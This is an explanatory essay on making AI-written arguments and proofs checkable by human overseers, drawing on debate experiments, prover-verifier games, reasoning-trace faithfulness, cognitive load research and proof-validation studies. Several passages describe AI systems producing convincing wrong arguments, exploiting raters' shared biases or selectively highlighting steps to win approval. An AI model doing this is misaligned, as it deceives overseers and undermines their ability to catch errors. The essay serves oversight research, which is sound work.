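# Designing AI-generated arguments and proofs that human overseers can check

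## What it means for a person to be able to check an argument

AI systems now write proofs, computer programs and recommendations that the people responsible for them could not have written themselves. The system usually gives an argument for its conclusion, such as a worked solution or a set of reasons with evidence. An overseer is the person who must decide whether to accept that output. The overseer usually knows less about the task than the system does, and often has only the argument to judge by.

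In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise*). In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Associated Press).

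*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. DeMillo and Lipton, two computer scientists who object strongly to such releases, argue that mathematics depends on a limited supply of human attention and that too many unread manuscripts will exhaust it. Their essay is a polemic, but readers can accept the point about attention and reject the rest. The way an argument is written affects how much attention a reader needs.

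### Where the question comes from

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers who train AI on human judgments need to study the humans. People have biases, lack specialist knowledge and have limited time to reason. An advanced system may give plausible-sounding answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see, even if it has no intent to deceive. A system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best.

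Irving and Askell hoped that a capable judge could follow an argument the judge could never have come up with, and check that it was consistent with itself and with facts the judge could look up. They did not know whether people are good enough at this. They guessed that arguments from an AI would extend what judges above some threshold of ability can decide correctly, but would amplify the biases of judges below it. They called this an intuition and asked for experiments.

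Language models in 2019 were too weak to argue about anything interesting, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take the AI's role. They also set conditions for a useful test. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge needs at least some facts to check. Nothing incidental, such as tone of voice or a pause before a lie, should reveal who is lying. The same conditions apply to any test of whether people can check an argument.

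Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge was a layperson who misunderstood the question and so picked the lying expert as the honest one. The honest expert had little contact with the judge, never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a later debate on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask questions, and every judge identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell did not offer these trials as data, but the first shows how a correct argument can fail to convince someone who has misunderstood the question.

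The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since taken up the subject in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, and the part on systematic human error draws on Irving and Askell for its list of problems. It assumes that the model has more expertise than its raters, that someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs, and that the raters' verdicts feed back into training. A bias the raters share then does more damage than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, because the model can learn to exploit the bias.

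Several of AISI's open questions concern the reader more than the model:

- Should a verdict count for more when the rater is confident in it?
- Does extra time to reflect improve verdicts enough to make up for there being fewer of them?
- People who are not experts can judge how far to trust an expert's message by its tone, confidence or crispness. Do similar signals exist for AI models working in expert fields?
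- Do raters who have an AI assistant ignore it, or follow it slavishly?

AISI also wants researchers to test oversight procedures on real people. One problem it lists is whether small changes in a procedure's input produce large changes in its result, and it knew of no earlier work on this. Rewording an argument without changing its logic is one such small change.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal led from AISI, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. Psychologists have documented for decades how anchoring and irrelevant alternatives distort people's choices, but researchers have rarely applied that work to judgments of open-ended text.

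### Completeness and soundness

Checkability is the property that a given checker accepts correct arguments and rejects incorrect ones, including ones written to convince. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, split it into two parts, which they took from the theory of computation:

- **Completeness:** the system produces correct arguments and the checker accepts them.
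- **Soundness:** the checker rejects incorrect arguments, even when a system of the same kind has produced them in order to fool the checker.

Checking an argument means accepting it if it is correct and rejecting it if it contains an error. A reader can meet either requirement alone without checking anything, by accepting every argument or by rejecting every argument.

No person or language model is a perfectly complete or sound checker, so Kirchner and colleagues use looser versions of completeness and soundness. They look for a system that is usually right and a checker that accepts most of its correct solutions but rarely accepts wrong ones made convincing with limited effort. A soundness result therefore covers only the deceptive arguments that the researchers tried, and a more capable system might find others that fool the checker.

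Whether an argument is checkable depends on who or what is checking it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians ran several independent proof-checking programs on the Riemann proof and confirmed its steps, so the proof is checkable for those programs. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that he did not understand it yet, although he thought it very likely that a proof good enough for the computer would satisfy him too. Legibility is checkability for human readers, and researchers usually measure it by how accurately and quickly people judge whether an argument is correct.

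Many proposals for overseeing AI rest on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Sometimes this is true. Finding out whether 8,051 is prime takes some searching, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, disputes the general claim. An overseer needs little skill when an easy check exists, but unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no such check, so judging them takes much the same competence as doing the work. A student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may struggle to validate an AI's argument that relies on it.

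The paper argues this from principle and from studies of automation in fields such as aviation, so it leaves open how large the problem is for a given reader and a given proof. The example of 8,051 suggests that writers can partly address the problem by giving the reader something easy to check. Adding the two factors to the statement "8,051 is not prime" does this without changing the conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out how often a writer can do the same for a long argument.

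### Explanation, persuasion and readability

An argument is checkable, or legible, if a person can verify the solution without considering how the model reached it. Explainability concerns that process, and an explanation can be accurate even when the reasoning it describes is bad. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a system can have either property without the other. They give the example of courts, which publish written opinions so that others can examine the grounds for a decision. An opinion serves this purpose even if the judge reached her decision at the start of the trial.

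Persuasiveness is the tendency of an argument to win acceptance, whether it is right or wrong. A more checkable style widens the gap between how often readers accept correct arguments and how often they accept incorrect ones, whereas a more persuasive style raises both rates. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects if they only ask readers whether an argument was convincing, or if every argument they test is correct.

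Readability is how easily a reader gets through a text. A reader who loses the thread of an argument will probably not find an error in it, but a reader may also miss a false step because the text is smooth. *ReFIne* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason in a more trustworthy way, calls for an outline at the start, explicit links between steps and no distracting material, so that people can follow the logic and verify it. It treats clear organization as one requirement among several, and separately requires the model to assess each step and give a realistic estimate of the chance that its answer is correct.

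### Arguments and reasoning traces

Many current models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. The trace differs in purpose from an argument, though it looks like one and products often display it as one. An argument is written for a reader, and each step is meant to support the conclusion. A trace is text the model generates on the way to an answer, and it includes false starts and repeated self-checks. A mistake in a trace does no harm if the model later corrects it, but a mistaken step that an argument's conclusion depends on is a reason to reject the argument.

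A model's reasoning trace does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful when it does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps in a faithful trace played a causal part in the computation and that the conclusion depends on them. It also requires "completeness" and "soundness", which it uses to describe how well an explanation matches the model's computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. It also distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the reasoning in the trace is good.

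In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps in a solution affected the final answer. They took solutions to mathematics problems from small versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, and split each solution into steps. They had the model continue from each step 50 times and recorded how often it reached the original final answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that rate by clearly more than ten percentage points.

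In one trace, for a competition geometry problem, the model twice proposed to look for a mistake, in remarks that read almost alike. The first had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer, but the second led it to find a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the best achievable score. A model trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers but still did poorly on those with correct answers. The judges were all models, so the result bears on human readers only indirectly. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a person could tell from a fluent trace which steps were consequential.

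The smallest model seems to have written much of its text after the question was settled. When it wrote out long reasoning before answering, a correct ending was more likely than not from the first step onward in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% when it did not.

The faithfulness of a model's trace matters a great deal when an overseer wants to know why the model behaved as it did, but an overseer checking whether a proof is correct doesn't need the trace if there is a good argument to read.

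### Measuring how well people check

A reader judging an argument can accept an incorrect one (a false acceptance) or report an error in a correct one (a false alarm). Many studies combine the two into one accuracy figure, the share of all verdicts that were right, which can hide what an overseer most needs to know.

Suppose an AI produces 100 solutions and 10 of them are wrong. One reader accepts everything. Another reads carefully, catches 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 correct solutions.

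| | Errors caught (of 10) | False acceptances | False alarms (of 90) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Reads carefully | 8 | 2 | 9 | 89 |

The reader who did nothing has higher accuracy, but nobody would choose that reader if the solutions were drug doses or bridge designs.

Experimenters often avoid this by making half of the test items wrong. With the same rates of success, the careful reader would then catch 40 of 50 errors and flag 5 of 50 correct solutions, for 85 right verdicts. Accepting everything would score 50. The balanced test shows the reader's skill, but it makes the reader's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice, where errors are rarer. In the balanced test, 40 of 45 flags point to real errors. With 10 wrong solutions in 100, only 8 of 17 do. With 10 in 1,000, 99 of the reader's 107 flags would be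 false alarms, and a busy organization might stop investigating flags.

The share of solutions that are incorrect can determine which of two argument formats gives higher accuracy. For example, a new format might raise acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 90% and of incorrect ones from 30% to 60%. If 10 of 100 solutions are incorrect, accuracy rises from 79% to 85%, even though the number of incorrect solutions accepted doubles from 3 to 6. If half are incorrect, accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. Reporting separate error rates for correct and incorrect solutions avoids this confusion.

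Readers may behave differently when errors are rarer, but this arithmetic assumes they don't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When the students knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, they missed 51.1% of those images on average. The majority verdict of seven people had an even higher miss rate, because voting magnifies an error that most voters share.

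Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a commercial labeling platform, where 20% of the images to be labeled were cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous images when half of the practice images with feedback were cancerous, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The figures will not carry over directly to proofs, which can take an hour to follow, while looking at a cell takes a moment. But an overseer who has read fifty correct solutions in a row is in a similar position to a worker who has seen few cancerous images, and a test with half its items wrong would not detect the effect of errors being rare.

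Error localization means naming the step where an argument goes wrong. Requiring it makes a test harder to pass by guessing, since someone who flags solutions at random will be right about half the time when half the solutions are flawed, but will seldom name the faulty step. It also helps the author fix the right step, because a reader who rejects a solution for the wrong reason may lead the author to change a step that was correct.

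Time matters because checking has to fit into a working day. Irving and Askell capped one debate at 3,000 words and asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. Kirchner and colleagues also measured legibility with people working under a time limit. Whether a format that helps readers catch more errors but doubles the reading time is worth using depends on what else the overseer would do with the extra time. AISI notes that very easy and very hard choices both deserve a quick decision, leaving more time for the choices in between.

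Asking readers how confident they are shows whether they know when they have failed to check something. Readers who say they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. Irving and Askell asked their judges how confident they were before and after reading the debate. An argument that makes readers more confident without making them more accurate leaves them worse off, because an overseer who feels unsure can still ask for help.

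## How working memory limits what a reader can check

To judge a step in an argument, a reader needs to keep in mind what the step claims, the earlier results it relies on and the rule that connects them. Working memory, the mental store for information in current use, holds only a few items. The psychologist George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four in 2001. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory.

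John Sweller and other educational psychologists developed cognitive load theory from the 1980s onward to explain why some teaching materials overwhelm students. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 1998) describes a limited working memory and an effectively unlimited long-term memory. Long-term memory stores schemas, organized pieces of knowledge that a person can recall as a single item, or chunk. The limit on working memory applies to new information, so someone with the right schemas can work with far more material than a beginner.

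Sweller gives the example of chess masters and weekend players reproducing arrangements of pieces from memory. Masters did better only when the positions came from real games, because they had learned to recognize tens of thousands of such positions. With other arrangements, both groups were about 30% accurate. A mathematician's advantage in checking proofs may similarly shrink when an AI uses methods unlike any the mathematician has studied.

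### Counting what a reader must hold at once

*A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as anything a person needs to process and learn. Elements interact when a person must consider them at the same time to understand them. Chemical symbols do not interact, because a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about the symbol for chlorine. Learning all the symbols is hard because there are so many, but the load on working memory at any moment is low.

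An overseer's work can be hard because it takes a long time or because it requires keeping many things in mind at once. Confirming that 100 citations exist takes a long time, but the overseer can check each one separately. A half-page argument whose last line depends on six earlier conditions is much shorter but may still overload working memory.

Chen and colleagues count the elements involved in solving a/b = c for a by multiplying both sides by b and then cancelling.

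| What a novice has to take in | Elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The equation a/b = c | 5 | 5 |
| The goal of finding a | 1 | 6 |
| Multiplying the left side by b to remove the denominator, which gives ab/b | 4 | 10 |
| Multiplying the right side by b as well, to keep the sides equal | 3 | 13 |
| The new equation, ab/b = cb | 7 | 20 |
| Cancelling b on the left, which leaves a by itself | 7 | 27 |
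| The answer, a = cb | 1 | 28 |

All 28 elements interact, so at some point a novice has to consider them together to understand the solution. An expert can recall the whole procedure from long-term memory, and so has only about one element to consider.

Checking may take less than understanding. A reader can confirm that ab/b = cb follows from a/b = c by looking at two lines and one rule, and can then forget the first line and move on. This works only if the writer shows both lines. It also fails when an error depends on something further back, as in this well-known false proof, where a and b are equal and not zero:

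1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b
7. 2 = 1

Line 5 cancels a − b from both sides, which is invalid because a − b is zero. The step looks just like cancelling b in the algebra above, so the reader has to remember line 1 to notice the error. That is easy in a seven-line proof but much harder when the two lines are forty pages apart. If the writer had to state the condition "a − b is not zero" beside line 5, the reader would have a specific claim to compare with line 1.

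Chen and colleagues divide cognitive load into two types. Intrinsic load depends on the material and what the reader already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, so a better layout can reduce it. They also count the load from a poor choice of method as extraneous. In one study they cite, students had more trouble with algebra when they learned to apply the same operation to both sides of an equation than when they learned to move a term across and reverse its sign, because the first method involves more elements. An AI that can prove a result in several ways could therefore help its overseer by choosing a proof with fewer things to track.

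### Worked solutions

A worked example is a problem presented with an expert's step-by-step solution. In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples with students who spent the same time on conventional problem solving. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, the students who had studied examples later solved similar problems in roughly half the time and made a fifth as many errors. They had no such advantage on problems that differed even modestly from those they had studied.

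Later research supports the general finding. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies and found that studying worked examples raised performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. At that size, the average student who studied examples would outscore about 68% of those who did not. The benefit was smaller when some of the examples were incorrect or when students were prompted to explain the examples to themselves.

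Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the reader's freedom to look at a few elements of a written solution at a time and ignore the rest. Someone solving a problem has to think about the starting point, the goal and the possible moves all at once, and may spend effort on dead ends.

An AI's solution gives its overseer the same freedom. A full solution should be easier to judge than a bare answer that the overseer has to work out again, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to confirm. But a reader who looks at a few elements at a time is also the most likely to accept line 5 of the false proof. Sweller and Cooper's results also suggest that reading ten correct solutions of one type may do little to prepare an overseer for an eleventh that works differently.

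### Keeping related information together

Students often have to look back and forth between a diagram and the text that explains it. Sweller and Rohani Tarmizi called the resulting loss of learning the split-attention effect. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes Sweller and Rohani Tarmizi's 1988 experiments on circle geometry. In one, a control group solved problems in the usual way, while another group worked through six pairs of problems, with a solution provided for the first problem in each pair. The diagrams and the text were separate. The solutions did not help, and the control group was faster on the final test.

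In two further experiments, Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanations into the diagrams. Students who studied these examples learned more than those who solved problems or studied examples with the explanations separate from the diagrams. Ward and Sweller later found similar results with optics homework in high school physics classes.

Chen and colleagues compare the two layouts for a short problem about angles. When the text and diagram are separate, they count about 8 elements, most of which come from searching the diagram for the angles named in the text. They count 2 when each step is written at the right place in the diagram.

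Zhang (2024), in *Does Presentation Size of Instructional Materials Influence the Split-Attention Effect?*, cites two meta-analyses, by Ginns and by Schroeder and Cenkci, that confirmed the split-attention effect across subjects. In Ginns's analysis, integrating complex material had a large effect (0.78 standard deviations), while integrating simple material had a small effect (0.28) that was not statistically significant.

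Labels can be too close to the picture they describe. *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure* (2019) reports two experiments, with 98 and 85 participants, that varied the distance between a picture and its labels. Participants who saw the labels at a medium distance were best at applying what they had learned, possibly because labels packed tightly together are hard to tell apart.

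The split-attention effect suggests putting each definition, assumption and figure next to the step that uses it. Suppose a pharmacist is checking a dose that an AI has calculated. If the formula is on the first page and the patient's weight is on the third, the pharmacist has to remember one while looking for the other. Printing both beside the calculation makes this unnecessary.

When an AI repeats a definition, it may change the wording, by mistake or because the altered version makes the step work. A reader who relies on the nearby copy would not notice. Students in these experiments did not face this risk. Software can prevent such changes by inserting the original text.

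### Repetition, division and labels

The redundancy effect is the harm to learning caused by material that repeats what the reader already has, such as a paragraph describing a diagram that is clear on its own. Chen and colleagues cite four experiments from 1994 in which Sweller and Paul Chandler taught people to use computer programs. Redundancy and split attention had large effects when the material had many interacting elements and no effect when it had few. Presenting each fact only once should therefore matter most in the parts of an argument where many elements interact.

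Advice to cut repetition may be worse for checking than for learning. If an AI's report gives a failure rate as 12% in the text and 21% in a chart, the reader knows that at least one figure is wrong, which they couldn't tell from seeing the rate only once. Repetition helps in this way only when the two figures come from separate sources or calculations. If the AI drew the chart from the same mistaken number it used in the text, the figures will match and the repetition won't reveal the error.

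Segmenting means dividing material into parts that the reader can take one at a time. The encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* describes an experiment by Spanjers and colleagues (2011) in which segmenting helped learners who knew little about the subject but not those who knew more. Segmenting an argument should also help a non-expert overseer, as long as each part states what it uses from earlier parts.

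Signalling means using cues such as headings, labels or highlighting to point out what matters. Atkinson and colleagues recommend that worked examples label their subgoals or separate them visibly. In one of their illustrations, the problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one from a box of three red and two white, without putting the first ball back. The solution has three numbered steps, and the second gives the number of balls left (4), the number of those that are white (2) and the probability of drawing a white one (2/4).

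This layout would make a common mistake easy to see. Someone who forgot that the first ball stays out would write 2/5 in the second step, directly under the line showing that four balls are left. If the solution gave only the final product, 6/25 instead of the correct 3/10, the reader would have to redo the problem to find the error.

Labels direct the reader's attention, and the AI usually chooses them. A system trained to win approval could learn to highlight its strongest steps. Labels that follow a fixed rule, such as marking every assumption, make this harder.

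### Readers who already know the subject

Help for beginners can hinder people who know more. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) gave inexperienced trade apprentices in mechanics either worked examples to study or problems to solve. At first, the apprentices who studied examples did better on later tasks and reported less mental load. Once the apprentices had more experience, solving problems worked better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

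A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, reported in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education. *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* (Adeniji, 2023) describes a smaller study of 72 students aged 14 to 15. Worked examples improved scores overall, but part of the gain was lost by a later test, and the effect reversed for high-ability students.

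"Expertise" in this research means knowledge of a particular kind of task, not professional standing. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, ties the effect to what learners know about the domain. An experienced surgeon may need every step of a statistical argument but no explanation of the anatomy in the same report.

This suggests giving different readers different versions of an argument. It is hard to tell which version a person needs because prior knowledge varies by degrees. Learning and the Brain advises teachers to ask students questions at the start of a unit, and an organization could do the same with its overseers. The versions also have to contain the same argument. If a specialist approves a short version and a manager acts on a longer one, the specialist has not checked the steps that the AI added.

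### Measuring the types of load

Researchers disagree about how many types of load there are and whether anyone can measure them separately. In 2011, Kalyuga wrote that most descriptions of the theory included a third type, germane load, which comes from the effort of learning itself. Chen and colleagues use only intrinsic and extraneous load.

Experimenters often ask people to rate their mental effort, as Kalyuga and colleagues did with the apprentices, but a single rating doesn't separate the effort caused by the material from the effort caused by the layout. Higher test scores with a new layout aren't enough to establish that extraneous load fell. Two meta-analyses had supported placing related words and pictures together, but nobody had systematically reviewed whether lower extraneous load was the reason. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) examined this question in *Do Measures of Cognitive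 Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*.

Counting elements avoids self-reports but relies on the judgment of the person counting. In the algebra example, Chen and colleagues count each symbol in the first equation as an element but count the whole answer as a single element. They also count at least 16 interacting elements in a short passage about a rare genetic syndrome, although several are separate symptoms that a reader could learn one by one.

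Chen and colleagues accept that the counts are estimates and say that most experiments therefore compare materials that differ greatly. A writer can use the theory to predict that a proof with half its steps missing will overload a beginner, but can't use it to decide reliably whether a page should have five definitions or six.

### Does an easier text get a less critical reading?

Most of the experiments on layout measured how well students solved problems afterwards. The students had little reason to doubt a solution that their teacher or a researcher gave them. An overseer has to doubt it, and may never need to solve a similar problem. A better layout should leave the overseer with more spare working memory, but some people will use it to look for errors and others will finish sooner. To find out whether a better layout helps people catch errors, researchers would need to show them the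 same correct and incorrect solutions in two layouts and record false acceptances, false alarms and reading time.

Some psychologists have suggested that fluency, the ease with which a person processes something, is itself a problem in reading. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* describes the idea that easy text encourages quick, intuitive answers, while a hard-to-read font signals that the task is difficult and prompts slower thinking. If this were right, an organization could make its overseers more careful by using a harder-to-read font.

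People sometimes overlook a wrong word in a question, an error called a semantic illusion. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Some researchers have reported that people make this error less often when the text is hard to read, which is the finding most relevant to checking. The same article lists similar results for other kinds of reasoning, along with several studies that did not find or replicate them.

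In a well-known study, Adam Alter and colleagues found that people judged reasoning problems more accurately when the font was hard to read. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that this result has been hard to replicate. It also criticizes the original study and the attempted replication for measuring only the proportion of correct answers. That measure cannot show whether a hard-to-read font improves people's judgment or just makes them reject more arguments, valid or not.

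Research on memory gives little more support. A meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues of 25 articles with 3,135 participants, cited in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, found that hard-to-read text had no effect on recall (−0.01 standard deviations). In *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect*, Geller, Gomez and colleagues (2025) list several studies that found that Sans Forgetica, a font with slanted, broken letters designed as a memory aid, worked no better than ordinary fonts.

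Geller and colleagues did find that heavy blurring helped people remember words. In their first experiment, 216 participants saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a word. The 84 real words were clear, slightly blurred or heavily blurred. In a surprise memory test, participants recognized the heavily blurred words best, while slight blurring did not help. In a later experiment, heavy blurring helped only with common words.

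Earlier studies had found that such benefits disappear when people expect a test. Overseers always know they will have to make a judgment, which is more like expecting a test than taking a surprise one. Recognizing single words is also very different from following an argument, and heavy blurring would slow down every reader.

Hard-to-read text changes how people feel about what they read. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* describes studies in which people rated such text as more difficult or its subject as more dangerous, usually with no change in how well they performed. An overseer who found an argument hard to read has therefore not necessarily checked it well.

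There is little reason, then, to make an argument hard to read on purpose. But these experiments changed only how the words looked, so they do not show that people read critically when an argument is easy to follow because the writer left out the difficult steps.

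## How people read proofs, and what self-explanation changes

Researchers in mathematics education distinguish between comprehension, which is understanding a proof that the reader assumes is correct, and validation, which is deciding whether a proof is correct. An overseer's job is validation. Studies use different tests for the two, and a reader can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What judging a proof involves

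A reader validating a proof checks that each statement is true or follows from earlier ones, and that together they prove what the author claimed. Here is a university student's argument that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too (n is a positive whole number):

1. n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
2. So n × n = 3x.
3. So 3 divides n.

Line 2 only rewrites line 1. Line 3 needs a further rule, that a prime number dividing a product must divide one of its factors. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for a general rule like this, often unstated, that justifies the move from one step of an argument to the next. If we replace 3 with 4, the three lines look just as good, but the conclusion is false, because the square of 6 is 36, a multiple of 4, and 6 is not. The argument works for 3 because 3 is prime, which the student never mentions.

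*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) describes three tasks a reader faces at each step of a proof: noticing that the step needs a warrant, working out which warrant the author had in mind, and deciding whether it is valid. Authors leave out warrants they think are obvious, and an overseer who knows less than the author may be unable to supply them.

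A reader can confirm every calculation and still miss a fault in the argument as a whole. Another student, trying to prove the same claim, assumed that n² is a multiple of 3 and wrote n = 3m in the next line. The algebra that follows is correct, but n = 3m is what the student was supposed to prove. At best, the argument proves the converse: if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too.

### How well students catch errors

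Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed eight undergraduates these two arguments and two others for the same claim, one a correct proof and the other containing many errors. The students were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each read the arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and then went back over all four.

The share of the students' verdicts that were correct rose from 46% at first to 81% by the end. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told them whether an argument was a proof, but answered general questions and prompted them to keep thinking. The improvement could have come from the prompts, the second reading or the chance to compare four arguments.

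The gain is smaller if we count only false acceptances. In each round, the eight students gave 24 verdicts on the three flawed arguments. They accepted a flawed argument 8 times at first and 6 times at the end. Rejections rose from 10 to 18, mostly because students could say "unsure" at first but had to decide at the end.

Most of the errors the students noticed were in notation or calculation. Several spent a long time on faulty algebra in the error-filled argument, although those mistakes did not affect its conclusion. One student read that argument for 15 minutes and accepted it. Another judged the argument for the converse to be a proof and said "this one is the easiest for me to understand". Only two students pointed out that this argument proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the claim themselves earlier in the interview.

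The students described their methods well, saying that they went through proofs step by step and made sure that everything had support. Selden and Selden concluded that what students say about how they read proofs is a poor guide to whether they can validate one. An organization that asks its overseers how they check AI output could be misled in the same way.

Students may also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason, according to Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008). The students' success rate would be 46% if every rejection counted, but about 15% if they also had to locate the error. Weber adds that most of the students did not infer and check warrants,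 the reasons why a step follows from earlier ones.

### How mathematicians check a proof

Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging the same four student arguments, followed by up to four harder ones of the kind an expository journal might receive. Seven of the eight checked an argument's structure before going through it line by line. They identified the method of proof, such as proof by contradiction, and checked that the argument's assumptions suited that method. One mathematician rejected the argument for the converse as soon as he saw that it assumed its conclusion.

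The mathematicians read 225 statements that needed checking. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, in several ways:

| How they satisfied themselves | Statements |
|---|---|
| Constructing a short proof of the step | 15 |
| Giving an informal reason based on the properties involved | 33 |
| Trying examples | 19 |
| Other | 10 |

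In seven cases, a mathematician tried a number, saw why the statement held for it and realized that the same reason applied to every number. In six, the mathematician looked for a counterexample and accepted the statement after failing to find one. In two, a single example convinced the mathematician. These methods would not be acceptable in a written proof, but they are quick, and the mathematicians often chose good examples by using what they knew about numbers. A non-expert who used the same methods might pick examples that don't test the statement.

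The next table shows how many readers accepted each student argument. The first two columns cover the students in Selden and Selden's interviews. The others cover the mathematicians in Weber's study and the first-year undergraduates and mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study. Inglis and Alcock's participants judged the arguments without an interviewer.

| Argument | Interviewed students, at first (of 8) | The same students, at the end (of 8) | First-year undergraduates (of 18) | Weber's mathematicians (of 8) | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians (of 12) |
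|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but awkwardly written | 5 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Missing warrant | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Proves the converse | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

No mathematician accepted either of the arguments with clear mistakes, but they disagreed about the other two. Five of the twelve mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected the argument that Selden and Selden considered a correct proof. One complained that its parts were in the wrong order and that the student had not explained them. The twelve split evenly over an argument about the integral of 1/x. Some thought its author had left too many assumptions unstated.

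Some of these mathematicians may have missed a flaw that others saw, or they may have had different standards for what an author can leave out. Weber's interviews support the second explanation for the argument with the missing warrant. All eight recognized the rule about primes that would complete it, but they hesitated because they didn't know whether the student's class had already proved it. Inglis and colleagues reported in 2013 that mathematicians in a substantially larger sample also disagreed about whether an elementary proof was valid.

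In tests of AI-written arguments, researchers cannot fairly mark a reader wrong for accepting an argument if experts disagree about whether it is valid. Telling readers which results they may take for granted would remove some of the disagreement. An overseer needs the same information, since an AI may rely on a theorem the overseer has never heard of.

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians also said that they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said that they were more likely to assume that a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. One said that when a colleague's step looked odd, he worked hard to find a justification. Giving colleagues the benefit of the doubt is a reasonable way to save time when they are usually right. An overseer who has come to trust an AI system may do the same, and would then be least suspicious of errors from the most reliable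 systems.

### Where readers look

Thinking aloud can change how people read, and people can be wrong about how they read. Inglis and Alcock therefore used a screen with hidden cameras to record where 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians looked as they each judged six arguments at their own pace. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time.

The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, where authors usually put the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another more often, an average of 78.8 times per proof compared with 53.3 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighboring lines.

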